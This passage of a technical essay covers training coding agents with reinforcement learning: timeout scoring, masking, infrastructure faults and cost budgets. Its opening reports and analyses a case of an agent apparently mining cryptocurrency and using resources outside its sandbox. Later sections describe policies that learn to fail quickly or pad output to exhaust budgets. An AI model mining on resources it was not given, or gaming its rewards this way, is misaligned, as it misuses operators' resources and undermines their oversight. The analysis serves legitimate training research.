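| Undirected exploration | Mining is rare, occurs in unrelated tasks and doesn't improve scores | The frequency of mining by task and training step |
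| Contaminated task or package | Mining recurs with the same task or package, even when another model does the task | Installation logs, and reruns with a different model |
| Outside compromise | Mining also occurs between episodes or on machines without an agent | Login, network and process records |

The payout address would be especially informative, because a miner normally needs one to direct its earnings, but the developers published none. If the agent had created a new wallet and kept the key, the case for resource-seeking would be much stronger. A placeholder address from a tutorial would suggest copying. An address that security researchers knew from earlier attacks would point to an outsider or a contaminated package.

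Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately replied to Axios or The Block in March 2026. That month, the account FutureLab2025, which readers took to represent Alibaba, posted an explanation on X. The post said that a model assigned to investigate unusual processor use on a server went beyond its instructions and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. It also said this happened in an isolated sandbox and affected nothing outside it.

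If the post is accurate, the mining was a misguided attempt to do the task. That would make imitation a more likely explanation, since miners are a common cause of unexplained processor use. The mining might also have affected the reward, for example if a test checked whether the agent had identified a suspicious process.

But the post doesn't fit the original account well. *Let It Flow* describes violations in multiple runs, GPUs diverted from training, and activity outside the intended sandbox, while the post describes a single task with no outside effects. The two accounts may concern different events, or one may be wrong. The post included no logs or figures that would help settle this.

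## What a cut-off episode teaches the agent

Whether training encouraged ROME to mine depends on how the mining episodes scored. Scoring also determines whether training encourages hangs, loops and fork bombs, but a limit often ends those episodes before the agent has submitted anything. The trainer can then score the attempt as a failure, subtract a penalty, grade whatever work exists or leave the attempt out, and each choice affects the policy differently.

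### Termination and truncation

An episode terminates when the task itself ends, for example when the agent submits its patch. It is truncated if an outside limit stops it before then. If an agent fixing a bug is halfway through a build when its 3,000 seconds run out, the episode is truncated, and nobody knows whether the attempt would have succeeded.

Truncation happens when a limit on time, turns or tokens stops the whole episode. After a command timeout, the episode continues, so the agent gets an error, can try something else, and earns a reward based on its final patch.

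In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue that how a trainer should treat a time limit depends on why it exists. Most of their argument concerns methods with a critic, which estimates v(s), the total reward the agent can still expect from state s. After each step, training moves this estimate towards a target y. In the formulas below, r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, T is the limit and t is the number of steps already taken.

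Some limits are part of the task, as in a chess game with a clock. The target is then

y = r, if the episode has ended for any reason, including the limit
y = r + γ · v(s′, T − t − 1), otherwise

The critic takes the remaining time as an input, and the agent has to observe it too. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which jumping earns 1 point but lands the agent in a trap that subtracts 1 point at every later step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment. An agent that can't observe the remaining time can't learn this plan, so the best it can do is never jump.

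Other limits exist only to make training more efficient, for example by restarting the agent often so that it sees more varied situations. Here the target should still include the reward the agent could have earned after the cut-off:

y = r, if the task itself has ended
y = r + γ · v(s′), otherwise, including at the cut-off

When Pardo and colleagues treated a 300-step limit as part of the task, a simulated one-legged robot learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, which gained distance but would have made it fall had the episode continued. With the second target, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps from training episodes of only 200 steps.

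For a coding agent, the reward normally arrives only after the tests run, so r is zero at a cut-off. Suppose the critic estimates that an interrupted attempt had a 60% chance of passing. With γ = 1, the target is 0 if the cut-off is treated as the end of the task, and 0.6 if the critic's estimate is added to r. A target of 0 is right if users will impose the same limit, and 0.6 is right if the limit exists only to free up machines during training.

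*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes the second view for tasks where an agent must reach a goal as quickly as possible. It recommends treating the time limit as a setting the learning system can adjust, because the limit strongly affects how often an untrained policy reaches the goal. A trainer could likewise give coding agents more time than users will, but the policy may then learn methods too slow for those users.

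The second target can be wrong for a command that never finishes. While the agent waits, its state stays the same and it earns no reward, so the target is γ · v(s). If γ is 0.99, repeated updates shrink the estimate towards zero, which is the correct value for such a command. If γ is 1, the target equals the current estimate, so an estimate of 0.6 stays at 0.6. The critic may also be unable to distinguish an endless command from a slow build, since neither produces output while the agent waits.

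### Scoring one group in five ways

GRPO has no critic, so it has no v(s′) to use at a cut-off. The group mean doesn't replace it, because it measures how well the policy does on the task from the start, not how promising a particular half-finished attempt is. Pardo and colleagues note that methods that learn from complete returns, such as REINFORCE, avoid the errors of relying on a critic's estimates. But a truncated coding episode has no complete return unless the trainer assigns one.

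Take a group of eight attempts with three successes (reward 1), three ordinary failures (reward 0) and two timeouts. The advantages depend on how the trainer handles the timeouts:

| Treatment of the two timeouts | Success | Ordinary failure | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Remove them before normalising | +1.00 | −1.00 | no update |
| Score them 0, normalise, then mask them | +1.29 | −0.77 | no update |
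| Score them −1 | +1.12 | −0.16 | −1.44 |
| Grade the unfinished work (one passes) | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 and −1.00 |

If a timed-out episode scores 0, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. The policy then learns to avoid timing out exactly as much as it learns to avoid submitting a wrong patch.

If the trainer removes the timeouts before normalising, the other six advantages add up to zero, and on average the update pushes neither towards nor away from timing out. If the trainer masks them only after normalising, the timeouts still lower the group mean, the remaining advantages add up to +1.55, and the update favours finishing in general. In a simplified model with a single choice between succeeding, failing and hanging, this push against hanging is h times as strong as it would be if hanging scored 0, where h is the share of attempts that hang. With two timeouts in eight,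 it is a quarter as strong.

Scoring timeouts −1 makes them the worst outcome, but it shrinks the advantage of ordinary failures from −0.77 to −0.16, so the policy barely learns to avoid those failures. This happens only because ordinary failures score 0. If both score −1 and successes score +1, the advantages are the same as in the first row, because normalising cancels any shift or rescaling applied to all the scores.

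Grading the unfinished work recovers successes that would otherwise be lost, because an agent may have fixed a bug long before the limit and spent the remaining time checking its work. But a positive advantage applies to all of the agent's actions. If it fixed the bug and then hung because it started a web server without putting it in the background, the update makes both actions more likely.

### How a timeout penalty can reward quick failure

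The penalty has a worse effect on a task that the policy can't solve. Suppose six attempts fail normally and two time out. If the timeouts score 0 or the trainer leaves them out, all remaining rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal. If the timeouts score −1, the mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so an ordinary failure gets an advantage of +0.58 and a timeout gets −1.73. The update then makes the six ordinary failures more likely, including any in which the agent gave up after one command.

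A smaller penalty doesn't solve this. With −0.01 for a timeout, the mean is −0.0025 and the standard deviation is 0.0043, so ordinary failures again get +0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. A trainer that subtracts the mean but skips the division would give ordinary failures only +0.0025.

The problem also occurs in groups with a few successes. If each timeout costs c points, an ordinary failure gets a positive advantage whenever

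c × number of timeouts > number of successes

With a timeout penalty of c = 1, each failure in a group of one success, five failures and two timeouts gets an advantage of +0.21. With c = 0.25, failures get a positive advantage only if there are more than four timeouts for each success.

How often this matters depends on the tasks. When Du and colleagues screened a pool of coding tasks, a 27-billion-parameter model failed all four of its attempts on 72.7% of them. On a pool like that, a timeout penalty would mostly teach the policy to fail without timing out. Du and colleagues kept only the tasks that the model solved in one to three of its four attempts, which makes groups without a success less common.

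*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that ByteDance and Tsinghua University developed for mathematical reasoning. The method provides another protection by discarding every group in which all answers are right or all are wrong, and sampling more until the batch is full. It judges groups by correctness, not total reward, so a length penalty can't bring an all-wrong group back into the update. A group with one success and two timeouts would still be included.

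Du and colleagues also describe a run in which the policy did learn to fail quickly. On a pool of 449 tasks, the average number of turns per attempt fell from 18.9 to 0.96, and the reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050. The agent had stopped calling its tools and wrote shell commands in its text instead. Infrastructure failures didn't explain the collapse, and nothing suggests that a timeout penalty caused it. But by the end, every attempt in nearly every group was failing, so a timeout penalty would also have pushed the policy toward failing quickly wherever a longer attempt still timed out.

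### Experiments with masking and penalties

The most widely copied experiment comes from DAPO and concerns limits on text length. Yu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, sampling 16 answers to each problem, and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Plain GRPO, with a penalty for truncated answers, averaged 30% accuracy over 32 rounds of the test. Masking the truncated answers, which they call overlong filtering, raised this to 36% and made training more stable. They argue that a penalty can punish sound reasoning for being long, which confuses the model about whether the reasoning was valid.

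They later added a penalty that grows gradually as an answer approaches the limit. For an answer of L tokens, it is

0, if L ≤ 16,384
(16,384 − L) / 4,096, if 16,384 < L ≤ 20,480
−1, if L > 20,480

The trainer adds this penalty to +1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5, and a wrong one of the same length scores −1.5. A correct answer scores 0 even at the full 20,480 tokens, so it always scores higher than a wrong answer, however short. Among wrong answers, the short ones still score higher.

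Accuracy rose from 38% to 41% when Yu and colleagues added this penalty. They had already added the filter and another change to the algorithm, so the figures don't show how the penalty would perform alone. If the filter stayed on, the penalty could affect only answers that finished within the last 4,096 tokens, because the filter removed answers that were cut off.

*VL Norm* (2025) found no benefit from either technique when it added them to the rest of DAPO and tested them with a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, a number puzzle. The filter produced the longest answers, probably because overlong ones were no longer penalized. The gradual penalty produced the shortest, which limited exploration and lowered performance. The paper's own method, which changes how training averages over answers of different lengths, had the highest accuracy, 0.913.

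The two results are compatible. Yu and colleagues added the filter to plain GRPO, which was unstable, while the CountDown test added it to a method that already contained several other improvements. The CountDown test also used a much smaller model and a much smaller task. VL Norm's comparison favours its own method, but its finding about answer length is a direct warning about masking, because answers would be expected to get longer once overrunning is no longer penalised.

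Neither experiment involved an agent that runs commands. For coding agents, the published evidence consists mostly of training recipes. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) presents an agent trained from Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning alone. Its model card, *DeepSWE Preview*, describes "compact filtering", which masks an episode if it fills the context window (the text the model can take in at once), spends 20 minutes on generation or reaches the maximum number of steps. The agent solves 42.2% of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified on a single attempt. The recipe also changes how the trainer calculates advantages and corrects for length, so this score doesn't measure what the filtering contributed.

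NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, a guide to training its Nemotron Super3 model on coding tasks, also turns on overlong filtering. It samples 32 attempts per task and limits each to 200 turns, 3,600 seconds and 196,608 tokens. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) uses a penalty instead. It samples ten attempts per task and subtracts from the reward an amount that grows linearly with the number of steps beyond a threshold. Counting steps makes more sense than counting tokens if the aim is to discourage loops of short commands, but it does nothing about a single command that hangs.

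### Text limits and clock limits

DeepSWE's filter treats filling the context window and running out of time alike, although they provide different information about the agent. A policy that writes 150,000 tokens uses the same share of its token budget on a fast cluster as on a slow one, but its running time can double when other jobs keep the inference servers busy.

In LEGO-RL, Du and colleagues treat unfinished episodes differently depending on why they stopped. When an episode reaches its turn or token limit, they run the tests on the unfinished work and keep the result. When it hits a clock timeout or fails during setup, they leave it out of both the group mean and the update. Clock timeouts accounted for most of the exclusions with Claude Code as the agent software, and setup failures for most of them with OpenCode, even though both used the same sandbox system. The agent software evidently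 influences how often an episode runs out of time, so clock timeouts aren't purely an infrastructure fault.

These exclusions affect a larger share of groups than of episodes. If they are independent and remove 2.4% of episodes, the rate for the OpenHands software, about 18% of groups of eight lose at least one episode. At 7.1%, the rate for Claude Code, about 45% do. The advantages in those groups are then computed from seven or fewer episodes.

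The policy doesn't entirely control whether it reaches a token limit either. Command output also takes up context, so a program that prints a long log can push the agent to its limit. Clock time also often reflects the agent's choices. An agent that starts an infinite loop runs out of time on even the fastest cluster, and LEGO-RL would mask that episode too if the loop lasted until the episode's clock limit.

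In LEGO-RL, episodes that reach the token or turn limit receive an ordinary failing score. Even with that score, repetitive loops became more common during training, perhaps because the episodes grew longer.

Another possible reason is that LEGO-RL's loss function averages over the tokens in each episode, as the original GRPO does. A negative advantage then has less effect on each token of a long episode. Late in training, the average response was about 90,900 tokens long, so each token in a loop that filled the 170,000-token response budget would get only about half the weight of a token in an average response. Yu and colleagues saw a similar problem in mathematics, where very long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words, and averaging within each answer failed to discourage them. They switched to an average over all tokens in the group, which gives every token equal weight.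 Accuracy rose by only one point, but the answers grew longer at a healthier rate.

A hung command, by contrast, takes up time without adding text. An episode that hangs after 3,000 tokens concentrates its whole negative advantage on those tokens, including the sensible commands before the hang, because GRPO gives every action in an episode the same advantage.

### When masking helps and when it hides a problem

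The case for masking is easiest to see when a policy can choose between two methods. The careful method finishes within the limit half the time, and 80% of its finished attempts pass. The quick method always finishes and passes 50% of the time.

If timeouts score 0, the careful method succeeds 40% of the time and the quick one 50%, so training favours the quick method. If the trainer masks timeouts, only finished episodes count. The careful method then succeeds 80% of the time and the quick one still 50%, so training favours the careful method. Scoring 0 is right if the agent will face the same limit when people use it, because the quick method then solves more tasks. This is the first of Pardo and colleagues' two cases, in which the limit is part of the task.

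If users will allow much more time, the answer depends on what would have happened after the cut-off. The careful method's true success rate is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × x

where x is the share of cut-off attempts that would have passed with more time. The two methods are equally good at x = 20%. Above that, masking points training in the right direction, and below it, masking favours the worse method. Masking gives the same comparison as setting x to 80%, as though cut-off attempts were just as good as finished ones. This is generous, since attempts that run long are probably more often stuck or working on something hard.

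For runaways, x is close to zero, because an attempt stuck in an infinite loop wouldn't have passed however long it ran. If all the careful method's timeouts are hangs, its true success rate is 40%, but its rate under masking is still 80%. A policy can then get better at the attempts it finishes while hanging just as often as before, and a training chart that leaves out masked episodes will show only the improvement.

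A trainer could estimate x by letting a random sample of cut-off episodes continue, perhaps to three times the usual limit. A sample of 100 would usually be enough to tell whether x is nearer 5% or 50%. If each episode runs for a further 6,000 seconds, the sample uses about 167 hours of slot time, which is only about 20 minutes of full capacity for a trainer that runs 500 episodes at once.

Masking also wastes work, because every episode that reaches the limit has used its full share of time and the policy learns nothing from it. This is tolerable at the low exclusion rates in LEGO-RL. But a 20-minute limit on all of the agent's work would have cut off between 10% and 50% of the LEGO-RL episodes with published times, and masking that many would remove a large part of the training data, mostly from longer tasks.

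Scoring clock timeouts as failures is reasonable if the limit is generous, the cluster runs at a steady speed and nearly all timeouts are real hangs. If many timeouts come from overloaded machines, masking them does less damage, but the trainer then has to count the masked hangs separately. Setting shorter limits on individual commands makes this choice matter less, because an agent that gets an error after a hung command can still finish the episode and earn a normal score.

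### When the cluster is to blame

In Amazon's trainer, Yan and colleagues retry failures around the sandbox that the software recognises as infrastructure problems. If the retries still produce no test result, they sample a new attempt. A patch scores zero if it fails its tests or the grader can't apply it. They list both GLM-5, a language model from 2026, and LEGO-RL as projects that handle environment failures during training. Epoch AI describes a similar division for a coding benchmark, where agent timeouts count as failures but errors by the model provider or the infrastructure don't count.

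The rule prevents a great deal of false blame. In Amazon's campaign D, only 69.5% of about 1,036,000 attempts to start an agent session obtained a sandbox. If the trainer had scored the others as zero, it would have recorded about 316,000 failures by agents that never got to run a command. (Repeated attempts during outages inflate this figure.)

A single false zero does the most damage on tasks the policy has mastered. If all eight attempts pass, the group provides no signal. If the infrastructure then turns one pass into a zero, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The seven recorded passes each get an advantage of +0.38, and the correct attempt that scored zero gets −2.65, the lowest possible in a group of eight. In LEGO-RL, the share of tasks that the policy solved in all eight attempts grew during training, so the same rate of false zeros would do more harm later in a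 run.

False blame can also mislead the people who supervise training. In one run that Du and colleagues describe, the average test reward fell from 0.556 to 0.150 because a fault in task setup let only 60 of 172 attempts reach the tests. The drop made it look as if the policy had suddenly become much worse. In another experiment, they started four training runs from the same model and found initial test scores up to 2.4 percentage points apart. After they excluded attempts that the agent software had lost, the gap shrank to 0.8 points.

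A slow cluster is harder to deal with than a broken one because nothing reports an error. Suppose an attempt normally takes 2,400 seconds, the limit is 3,000, and running commands takes up 3.5% of the time, the highest share in the measurements described earlier. If commands take 45% longer because another job is keeping the same machine busy, the attempt gains only about 38 seconds. If the inference servers slow down by the same proportion, it gains about 1,050 seconds and times out, even though the agent has done nothing differently and its sandbox looks healthy.

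Recording what the episode was waiting for when it was cut off would settle many such cases. If it was waiting for the model's next turn, the agent can't have caused the delay with a hung command. If it was waiting for a command, the trainer can check whether other sandboxes on the machine slowed down at the same time, and can compare the eight attempts at the task. If six of them hang on the same command on six different machines, the command is more likely to be the cause than the machines.

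Test runs allow a more direct check, because the trainer still has the patch and can grade it again. If a slow machine causes a test run to time out 10% of the time, two timeouts in a row will happen only 1% of the time, whereas a patch with an endless loop will time out on every run. This works only if the second run is under different conditions, because a retry a few seconds later on the same overloaded cluster is likely to fail for the same reason.

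Some correct patches time out or crash on every retry because the limits don't suit the task. Yan and colleagues tested patches known to be correct on 2,401 tasks from SWE-Gym, another collection of coding problems. For 115 of the tasks, or 4.8%, the verdict depended on conditions such as network access, memory or processor limits. Twenty-two tasks involving the data library Modin ran out of memory with 8 GiB but passed with 16. A trainer that scores every failed test run as zero would teach the policy that its correct solutions to these tasks are wrong.

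Amazon's trainer therefore tests each task before training begins. The known solution has to pass under the job's exact settings, and an empty patch has to fail. This takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task. The check can't catch every case, since an agent may write a correct solution that needs more time or memory than the known one.

The opposite mistake is to blame the infrastructure for something the agent did. In an early version of Sandman, endless output from one command could kill the tool server. To the trainer, a sandbox that suddenly stops responding looks like a hardware or network fault, and the usual response is to retry.

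Suppose a policy crashes its sandbox in 20% of attempts at a task and passes half of the others. If the trainer retries every crash, the recorded success rate is 50%. Each recorded attempt takes 1.25 attempts on average, so the only trace of the crashes is a 25% increase in the number of sandboxes. Because the crashed attempts are left out of training, the policy does not learn to avoid the command that caused them. To prevent this, a trainer can limit the retries for each attempt and look for crashes that follow the same command in different sandboxes. A fault in the cluster should affect unrelated tasks as well, while a crash caused by the agent should recur whenever the policy writes that command.

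## Training an agent to stay within a budget

A penalty for timeouts affects only the episodes that reach the limit. An agent that finishes in 49 minutes under a 50-minute limit avoids the penalty, even if ten minutes would have been enough. To make an agent economical, the trainer has to measure the resources every episode uses and include that measurement in the training signal.

### A price on average cost

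The standard framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task through its states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and a reward for every step. The constrained version adds a cost for every step and a limit d. The trainer then looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

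where R is an episode's total reward, C is its total cost, and E is the average over the episodes the policy produces. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gives a more general version, which discounts later steps and allows several costs with separate limits. The idea is much older than language models. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) traces it to work by Kallenberg and Ross in the 1980s and to Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

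Many methods replace the limit with a price. They use the Lagrangian, which combines the reward and the constraint in one formula:

L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ × (E[C] − d)

Here π is the policy and λ, the multiplier, is a number that cannot be negative. The policy can't change λ × d, so in practice each episode scores R − λC, and λ acts as the price of one unit of cost. After every batch of episodes, the trainer adjusts the price with

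λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the limit is $1 per episode, a success scores 1 and η is 0.1. If the first batch averages $1.50, the price rises from 0 to 0.05 per dollar. If the second averages $1.40, it rises to 0.09, so an attempt that costs $2 now loses 0.18 points. Once the average drops below $1, the price starts to fall. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports this rise and fall in practice, although the cost there was the harmfulness of a model's answers.

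Engineers can also use the penalty on a resource to judge how much a larger budget would help. *CLAUSE* (2025) trains agents that search a graph of linked facts, with separate limits on graph connections, delay and tokens. Under standard mathematical conditions, the best multiplier for tokens (the penalty per token) equals the accuracy the agent would gain from one extra token of budget, so if the multiplier is zero, a larger token budget wouldn't help.

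It is hard to guess a good fixed penalty for token use. *LACONIC* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the penalty during training. When its developers fixed the penalty instead, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, a low penalty barely shortened the answers and a high one clearly reduced accuracy. The adjustable penalty gave better accuracy with much shorter answers.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* introduces an algorithm that estimates, before each update, how a small change to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then chooses the change with the largest predicted gain in reward among those it predicts will keep cost within the limit. These predictions can be wrong, so the policy may still exceed the limit during training.

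When every attempt at a task passes, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the size of a penalty on spending, just as it can cancel the size of a timeout penalty. If seven attempts cost $0.10 and one costs $0.20, the expensive one gets an advantage of −2.65 however small the penalty per dollar is. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) leaves out this division for that reason, along with GRPO's correction for length.

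### Rare disasters

A limit on average cost permits rare disasters. If 999 episodes cost $0.10 each and one costs $500, the average is

(999 × $0.10 + $500) / 1,000 ≈ $0.60

This average is well within a $1 limit, so the penalty on spending eventually falls to zero and the $500 episode loses no points for its cost. The trainer may also miss the problem, because with batches of 256 episodes, about 77% of batches contain no $500 episode and average exactly $0.10 per episode.

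Other guards treat the same policy differently:

| Guard | Effect on this policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of at most $1 | Allows it, at $0.60 | Ignores rare large costs |
| At most 1% of episodes over $1 | Allows it, at 0.1% | Ignores how large an overrun is |
| Average of the worst 1% at most $1 | Rejects it, at $50.09 | The trainer has to observe disasters first |
| Hard cap of $1 per episode | Stops the expensive episode at $1 | Can also stop useful work |
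| Remaining budget in the agent's input | None by itself | The agent can ignore it |

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* uses the second kind of guard. It gives each budget its own multiplier, which rises when the share of episodes over that budget exceeds a chosen level. Cheap episodes therefore can't offset expensive ones, but an overrun of one cent counts as much as one of $499.

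The third guard limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst episodes. If α is the share of episodes that count as the worst, then

CVaR = the smallest value, over all z, of z + E[max(C − z, 0)] / α

The best z here is $0.10, the ordinary cost. One episode in 1,000 exceeds it by $499.90, so the average excess is $0.4999. Dividing by α = 0.01 gives $49.99, and adding z gives $50.09. A policy can meet this limit only by making the disaster cheaper or much rarer. But a trainer usually estimates the worst 1% from two or three episodes in a batch of 256, and in most batches those episodes all cost $0.10. The estimate therefore varies widely between batches, and the policy learns to avoid the disaster only after causing it several times.

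A hard cap works the first time and reduces the average to about $0.10 if something outside the agent enforces it, but it treats every episode alike. If one task in ten legitimately costs $5 and the others cost $0.10, the average is $0.59. A limit on the average allows all of these tasks, while a $1 cap stops every $5 task. The operator can sensibly set the hard cap at the largest loss they can accept, perhaps $10, and use a price to keep ordinary spending low.

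### When the price is too high

Penalizing an agent for the time it uses can also make it skip useful work. Suppose that running the tests before submitting a patch raises the chance of success from 60% to 63%, and a success scores 1 point. Running the tests then adds 0.03 points to the expected score. If the tests take three minutes, running them raises the expected reward only when the penalty is below 0.01 points per minute. At 0.02 points per minute, the penalty for running them is 0.06 points, so training pushes the policy to submit without testing.

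Whether this is a mistake depends on what users would pay. At Amazon's estimated price of 23 cents an hour for a sandbox, three minutes cost about one cent. If a working fix is worth $10 to the user, raising the chance of one by three percentage points is worth 30 cents, so the agent should run the tests. A price of 0.01 per minute, which is 10 cents when a fix is worth $10, would be about 26 times too high.

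Runaways can push an adjustable price to such a level. Suppose ordinary episodes cost $0.50, but 2% of episodes hang and cost $50 each. The average is $1.49, so with a $1 limit the price rises in every batch until the policy learns to avoid the hangs. Meanwhile, the higher price also applies to test runs in the other episodes. A command timeout that ended each hang after $2 would lower the average to $0.53, and the price could stay at zero.

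A single penalty also ignores differences between tasks. The average gain of three points might be 15 points on the hardest fifth of tasks and nothing on the easier ones. A penalty that leads the policy to skip the test run on easy tasks is then useful, but it may also lead the policy to skip the run on some hard tasks before it has learned to tell them apart.

### Rushing, and using up the budget

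An agent near a limit has good reason to skip checks if exceeding the limit means losing all reward. Suppose the test run from the previous example has a 10% chance of running past the deadline, and an episode that does so scores 0. Running the tests then gives a 0.9 × 63% ≈ 57% chance of success, less than the 60% from submitting immediately. If the platform instead stopped the test run at the deadline and still accepted the patch, testing would remain worthwhile.

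The opposite problem is an agent that uses up its budget simply because it is available. A limit on average cost does not prevent this, because the penalty is zero as long as the average stays below d. Some rewards encourage it. *AgentTime* (2026), which tests whether agents can work for a requested length of time, notes that an earlier project, Timely Machine, rewards models for using their whole time budget. *AgentTime* separately records when an agent just sleeps until the time is up. Such an agent follows the instruction exactly but occupies its sandbox without doing any work.

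Some agents also keep spending because they misjudge their chances of success. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier agents to predict, at each step, upper and lower bounds on the resources they still needed, and to raise an alert if they were unlikely to finish. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were likely to fail. More capable agents had only somewhat better budget awareness (a correlation of about 0.35), but training can improve it.

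### Training models to reason to a given length

*L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025), the clearest early experiment, trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems within a token budget. Each prompt ended with an instruction such as "Think for 2,048 tokens", with the number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The prompt therefore gave the model its total budget, but the model had no running count of the tokens it had used.

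The first version, L1-Exact, learned from the reward

(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

This reward encourages the model to use its whole budget. With a target of 3,600 tokens, a model that solves the problem in 500 tokens scores 1 − 0.93 = 0.07, but it scores 1 if it pads its reasoning to 3,600. With a target of 4,000 tokens, the 500-token correct answer scores −0.05, which is less than a wrong answer of exactly 4,000 tokens would score.

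Aggarwal and Welleck then trained a second version, L1-Max, to treat the number as an upper limit. Its reward is

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) × clip(α × (limit − actual length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

where "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. A correct answer scores 0.5 at the limit, more if it is shorter and less if it is longer. Because the formula multiplies by correctness, every wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length. This avoids the main problem with timeout penalties, which can reward a policy for failing quickly.

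On mathematics problems, L1-Exact scored about 1% below the same base model trained without length targets, and L1-Max matched that model. With budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, the L1 models scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than s1, a method that cuts the reasoning off when the budget runs out or makes the model continue if it stops early. This is good evidence that a model trained with a budget uses it better than a model whose text is cut off.

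L1-Exact's average error of about 3% in mathematics understates how far its answers were from the requested length, because answers that were too long partly cancel out ones that were too short. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was 18%, or nearly 380 tokens on a request for 2,048. On other subjects, the average error was 21% for reasoning tasks and 41% for general knowledge. Another 500 training steps roughly halved both, but slightly reduced accuracy at long lengths. The main tests used lengths from 512 to 3,600 tokens, all within the training range, so they don't show whether the model could follow a limit of, say, 20,000.

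With a small budget, the model checked its work less. Words associated with self-correction and verification appeared about twice as often in 4,096-token answers as in 512-token answers. In one example from Aggarwal and Welleck, the short answer adds 104,976 and 186,624, gets 391,600, and so reaches the wrong result. The long answer gets the correct sum, 291,600, and checks it. A single selected example is weak evidence, but it shows the same trade-off as the skipped test run.

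Developers have since used the same rewards to train larger systems. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with the exact reward and about 100 with the maximum one, using five budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

Stating a budget in the prompt isn't enough if the reward doesn't depend on meeting it. *Engagement Process* (2026) compares several versions of a model trained with the same budgets, each paired with an instruction about the available time. Two versions were rewarded only for correct answers. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the version trained with a maximum of 8,000 tokens answered 78.6% of questions correctly, but only 28.4% both correctly and within the budget. The version trained with a maximum of 16,000 tokens answered 78.2% correctly, but only 3.7% both correctly and within the budget. The tighter hard limit evidently made answers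 shorter but did not teach the model to follow the budget in the prompt.

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, says that training under rigid token budgets often leaves models unable to use additional tokens on hard problems, so they cut their reasoning short. Moonshot's solution, called Toggle, alternates between two training phases. In one phase, a correct answer scores only if it fits a budget. The trainer sets this budget from the lengths of the model's own correct answers to that problem, and applies it only to problems the model already solves often enough. In the other phase, the model can use the full token limit without penalty.

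Toggle works through the reward, so the model doesn't need a budget in its input. When Moonshot tried it on an earlier model, K2 Thinking, answers became 25 to 30% shorter on average with almost no loss of accuracy. Training on mathematics and programming also shortened answers in other subjects. These tests didn't measure whether the model follows a new limit.

### Budgets for searches and time

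Agents have to budget their actions as well as the text they generate. *One Policy, Any Budget* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AnySearch, a method for training agents to answer questions with a limited number of searches. In the first phase of training, the budget is reduced in stages from five searches to one, and the agent is told at every turn how many searches it has used, how many remain and how many it is allowed in total. In the second phase, the agent is told only the total at the start, and the trainer gives it more practice with budgets where its accuracy is low.

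When the agent runs out of searches, the platform blocks further searches but still lets it reason and answer. Reaching the limit therefore doesn't make the episode fail, which limits rushing.

The reward for economy is

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) × (share of the budget unused) × (economy relative to other correct attempts)

The last factor is about 1 for the correct attempt with the fewest searches in its group and 0 for the one with the most. Suppose the budget is five and three correct attempts use two, three and four searches. Their scores are about 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and 0.2 × 0 = 0. The trainer then multiplies these scores by the group's success rate, so using fewer searches matters little on tasks the agent usually fails. The penalty for searching therefore adapts to the difficulty of each task, which a single multiplier can't do.

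With a budget of five searches, a 7-billion-parameter version of AnySearch answered 43.1% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks, compared with 40.3% for the best rival. Sun and colleagues then tested budgets of six to eight searches, which the agent had never had in training. On one benchmark, accuracy rose from about 40% with five searches to about 42% with eight, while a rival method levelled off at about 37%. The agent evidently used some of the extra searches well, though it was given at most three.

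Sun and colleagues varied the weight on economy in a smaller model:

| Weight on economy | Accuracy | Correct answers per search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 0.226 |
| Fixed at half the maximum | 36.6% | 0.334 |
| Fixed at the maximum | 35.4% | 0.328 |
| Adapted to the group's success rate | 37.5% | 0.342 |

The full fixed weight did worse than half that weight on both measures, as one would expect if it was set too high. (Sun and colleagues write that the full weight made searches more productive than the adaptive weight did, but their figures show the opposite.) More surprisingly, the model with no reward for economy was the least accurate. This may be because an economical agent retrieves fewer irrelevant documents, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

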